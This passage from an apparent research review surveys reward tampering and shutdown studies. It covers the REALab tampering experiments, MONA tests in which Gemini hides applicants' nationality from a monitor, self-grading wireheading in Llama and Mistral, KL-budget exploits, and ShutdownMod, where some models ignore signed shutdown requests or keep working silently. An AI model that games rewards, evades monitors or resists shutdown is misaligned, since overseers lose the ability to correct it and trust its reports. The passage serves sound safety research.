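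The argument does not require a table, so the theorem carries over to neural networks. However, it covers only the average direction of one update, not where training ends up. Uesato and colleagues could not prove convergence for networks. Their experiments also used PPO, a common refinement of policy gradients that limits the size of each update, so the equation need not hold exactly there.

The assumption about corruption is more restrictive, because it requires tampering to shift the feedback on every question by the same amount. If tampering replaced all feedback with a constant, the agent would learn nothing, and if it raised only the approval for tampering, the agent would learn to tamper.

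The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples. The feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. An episode counted as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
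| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with feedback it can't reach | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupled policy gradients matched the rate in the last row, which is how often an agent with nothing to gain disturbs the blocks. Decoupling accounted for only part of the improvement. Approval without decoupling had already cut tampering to 18 or 26 per cent, because those agents look only one step ahead and never prepare an opportunity to tamper. They tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples.

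The detector caught every episode with tampering when tested on an ordinary agent it had not seen in training. But an agent trained against the detector learned to tamper undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

The approval came from a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, so the experiment assumes a supervisor who knows what to do in every situation. *REALab* (2020) acknowledges that its simulated world offers few ways to tamper compared with reality. The blocks also play little part in the task, whereas a real assistant deals constantly with the people who rate it.

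### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

MONA, which rewards each step separately and adds an overseer's forecast of its later usefulness, applies the same idea to language models. Besides the programming test, Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to decide on invented loan applications. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The correct answer always agreed with nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70 per cent of the time, so the model would earn more reward by hiding the nationality in the rewritten text.

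The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor penalized almost nothing. The model's performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality in an application. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

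The theorem behind MONA also correctly indicated when the method would fail. In one variant, the researchers made the approval depend on the outcome: a frozen copy of the model finished the task, and they scored the copy's decision. This restored a path from the first step through the outcome to the reward, and the model again learned to pass along the nationality.

A third test used a grid where the agent should push one box into a hole but can score twice by blocking a camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) analysed the data the original team released for its neural-network runs. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5 per cent of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7 per cent. The MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9 per cent of episodes.

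That MONA agent had a perfect overseer. When Heath replaced the overseer with a classifier trained on examples, the best agent still never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and attributes the failures to too little training. The absence of cheating is therefore weak evidence, because an agent that can hardly push one box into a hole may not have learned to cheat yet.

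Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought those systems' risks were too limited to justify the loss of performance. They advised more monitoring for the time being, but warned that a capable model trained against a monitor may learn to hide the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect. They also expected one-step cheating to remain under MONA, such as code that recognizes the test cases and returns stored answers.

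### Models that grade themselves

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) returned to the original form of wireheading. Their lemma is that if one action always yields the maximum reward and honest work yields less, the agent takes that action. This is essentially Ring and Orseau's argument for an agent that is certain it has a delusion box.

The experiment is more informative. Africa and Ting trained two language models with 7 to 8 billion weights, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on sentiment classification, single-digit arithmetic and one-sentence summaries. In the first condition, the model graded its own answer and received that grade as its reward. In the second, it still graded itself, but its reward came from an outside measure of quality. In the third, it did not grade itself.

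When Llama's self-grades were the reward, its reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy was about 0.05. Without self-grading, accuracy was about 0.20. The average grade exceeded the accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade determined the reward and by about 0.55 when it didn't, so removing that link eliminated less than half of the excess on this task. The rest is ordinary overconfidence. For sentiment, where right and wrong are clear, the excess was only about 0.20 even with self-grades as the reward.

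Heath reports that Carson Denison and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models trained with human feedback can progress from telling users what they want to hear to subtler forms of reward tampering.

### Is reward what a trained network wants?

Alex Turner's essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* disputes the kind of thinking behind describing the self-grading models as wanting reward. In the policy-gradient rule, reward appears only as a multiplier that makes past actions more or less likely. The network need not receive the reward as an input or contain any estimate of it. It may learn habits that earned reward in training without having any interest in reward itself. Michael Cohen's reply, that an agent can tamper with whatever it takes as evidence of success, applies only to systems that learn their goals as they go.

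Turner's objection is right as a general claim about reinforcement learning. Langlois and Everitt reject the assumption, which they trace to Omohundro, that reinforcement learning always produces reward-maximizing behaviour. Efficient algorithms take shortcuts by assuming things about the world, and the resulting policies reflect those assumptions even when they are false. Uesato and colleagues found an example in their decoupled version of Q-learning, which corrects for asking for feedback on some actions more often than others. Without the correction, the algorithm receives the same kind of feedback but can converge to tampering. In the apple world, leaving it out raised tampering from 12 to 19 per cent. So nobody can tell from a system's reward alone what it will end up optimizing.

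Language models bring habits from earlier training. In one run of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so that the model earned more for mentioning nationality. The model still left nationality out and passed the information on covertly. They suspect that it was already biased against mentioning nationality and so rarely tried it. Similarly, Mistral-7B kept an accuracy of about 0.75 in arithmetic while it inflated its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable model may treat good answers and high grades as two sources of reward, but only the grade earned reward in that condition, so the accuracy looks more like an existing skill that the reward did not discourage.

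A more capable network might still come to pursue reward. Testing this would require putting a trained network in a new situation where its habits lead to different actions from those that earn reward. The CoinRun agent failed such a test by running past the moved coin, but an agent that small may not have been able to represent reward at all.

The dispute matters least for the results behind decoupled approval and MONA, because they concern which behaviour training reinforces and don't require the network to have goals. It matters much more for Cohen's argument about tampering, which starts with an agent that forms hypotheses about its reward and plans to get more of it. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is somewhere in between, because the learned goal can differ from the training reward but is still a reward function.

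### Staying close to human behaviour

Developers of language models don't usually maximize a reward without limit. They start from a base model that has learned to predict human text and penalize the trained model for moving away from it. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(\text{text})}{\beta(\text{text})}\right]$$

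where $\pi$ is the trained model, $\beta$ the base model, and the average is over texts that $\pi$ produces. If the base model behaves in a certain way with probability $p$, a model can behave that way every time at a cost of $\ln(1/p)$. A budget of 10 units, called nats, therefore allows anything the base model does at least once in about 22,000 conversations.

This resembles Taylor's proposal to sample from the better part of a trusted distribution, and it has a similar weakness, because the base model only approximates the people it learned from. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, proved that a perfect Bayesian imitator would make a poor safeguard. Let E be an event that has never happened before. For every program that imitates the trusted people, there is a slightly longer one that imitates them until E happens and then pursues near-maximal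 reward. Both fit all past behaviour equally well. If the addition is $\Delta$ bits long, the imitator must assign at least about $2^{-\Delta}$ of its belief to programs of the second kind. A trained agent can then wait for E and switch to pursuing reward with a total divergence of at most $\Delta$ bits, even if the people would never behave like that.

The Golden Handcuffs agent is safe for much the same reason that this agent is dangerous. In both cases, a Bayesian learner can't dismiss a short program whose behaviour changes when E first occurs. More data hardly helps the learner rule out such programs, because the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

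The additional program has to recognize E and search for a rewarding plan. A realistic program might need a thousand bits, or about 690 nats, far more than a strict limit for one conversation would allow. But the program's length doesn't depend on how long the agent runs. At an average of 0.1 nats per token, the agent's total reaches 1,000 nats after 10,000 tokens, so a limit per token offers little protection over a long deployment.

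Cohen and colleagues looked for the same weakness in Mixtral, an open language model. The trained agent played a teacher and earned reward for how positive the student's replies sounded, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the base model wrote the student's part. With a budget of 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher did the same less consistently. Most of the budget use came at the beginning, and continuing the silence used little more. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of conversations and preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat teacher 89 per cent of the time.

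Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains such a teacher. If they are right, the agent stayed within its budget when measured against the model of human behaviour, but not when measured against actual human behaviour. The result supports one step of the theoretical argument, that an agent can reach simple but inhuman behaviour using little of its budget. It doesn't confirm that strategies with near-maximal reward are simple, and the agent did not wait for any unprecedented event.

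Their remedy is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible models gives it. As long as the true model of the trusted people is among these, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than they do. An agent that stays within its budget relative to the imitator therefore also stays within it relative to the people. The imitator's probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. Nobody knows how to approximate this imitator efficiently. An ensemble of networks might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to endorse using one when mistakes could be catastrophic, because it may leave out the model that matters.

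### Shutdown requests to language models

Turner and Tadepalli's explanation for the lack of resistance in 2022 was that agents couldn't learn it. That no longer suffices, because language models now carry out long programming tasks. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded sessions of such work and observed how seven models responded. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (recordings of real developers at work). Six versions of the request and ten insertion points gave 63,000 tests across the seven models.

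In the main experiment, a model could check a digital signature to verify whether a request came from its operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. The table compares these runs with a smaller experiment without signatures. The last column shows how often a model wrongly stopped because of a fake request planted in a file or query result.

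| Model | SWE-bench: signed / unsigned | Terminal-Bench: signed / unsigned | Stopped by a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% / 8.7% | 11.7% / 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% / 16.0% | 8.5% / 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% / 11.0% | 3.9% / 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% / 6.7% | 1.1% / 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.4% / 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
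| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% / 0.3% | 0.3% / 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% / 3.7% | 0.0% / 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signatures, much of the apparent resistance may be reasonable suspicion, since the models that were hardest to stop with a genuine request were often also the hardest to fool. But on SWE-chat, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and received confirmation, so doubt about the sender does not explain all of them. The most common reason the models gave there was that the task came first. Without signatures, 77 per cent of the failures were silent, meaning the model kept working without refusing or asking for a delay.

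This test shares only its vocabulary with the theorems, and its results are hard to connect with them. Safe interruptibility concerns what an agent learns from repeated interruptions, and these models learned nothing during the test. The power-seeking theorems are about how many possible goals have a given property, which doesn't predict how a particular trained model will respond. Most of these models nearly always stopped when they received a signed request to do so.

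The results bear more directly on Thorstad's point that an agent with any respect for human wishes treats an urgent request differently from an ordinary obstacle. The wording of the request made a large difference. Without signatures, a message saying that a human overseer had requested an emergency halt failed to stop the model in 0.9 per cent of tests on SWE-bench and 3.1 per cent on Terminal-Bench. A warning that the model had used 95 per cent of its token budget and must stop at once failed in 20.6 and 31.1 per cent respectively. Some models took the warning as a reason to finish faster. This fits Thorstad's view, although no request in the test warned of a catastrophe.

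Biyani and colleagues measured what models do once a request arrives, so a model that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. They cite separate experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), in which some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. The test by Biyani and colleagues also covers only goals given in the model's instructions. A goal acquired in training, the kind that Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is about, might produce more resistance, and Biyani and colleagues propose testing models deliberately trained to have one.
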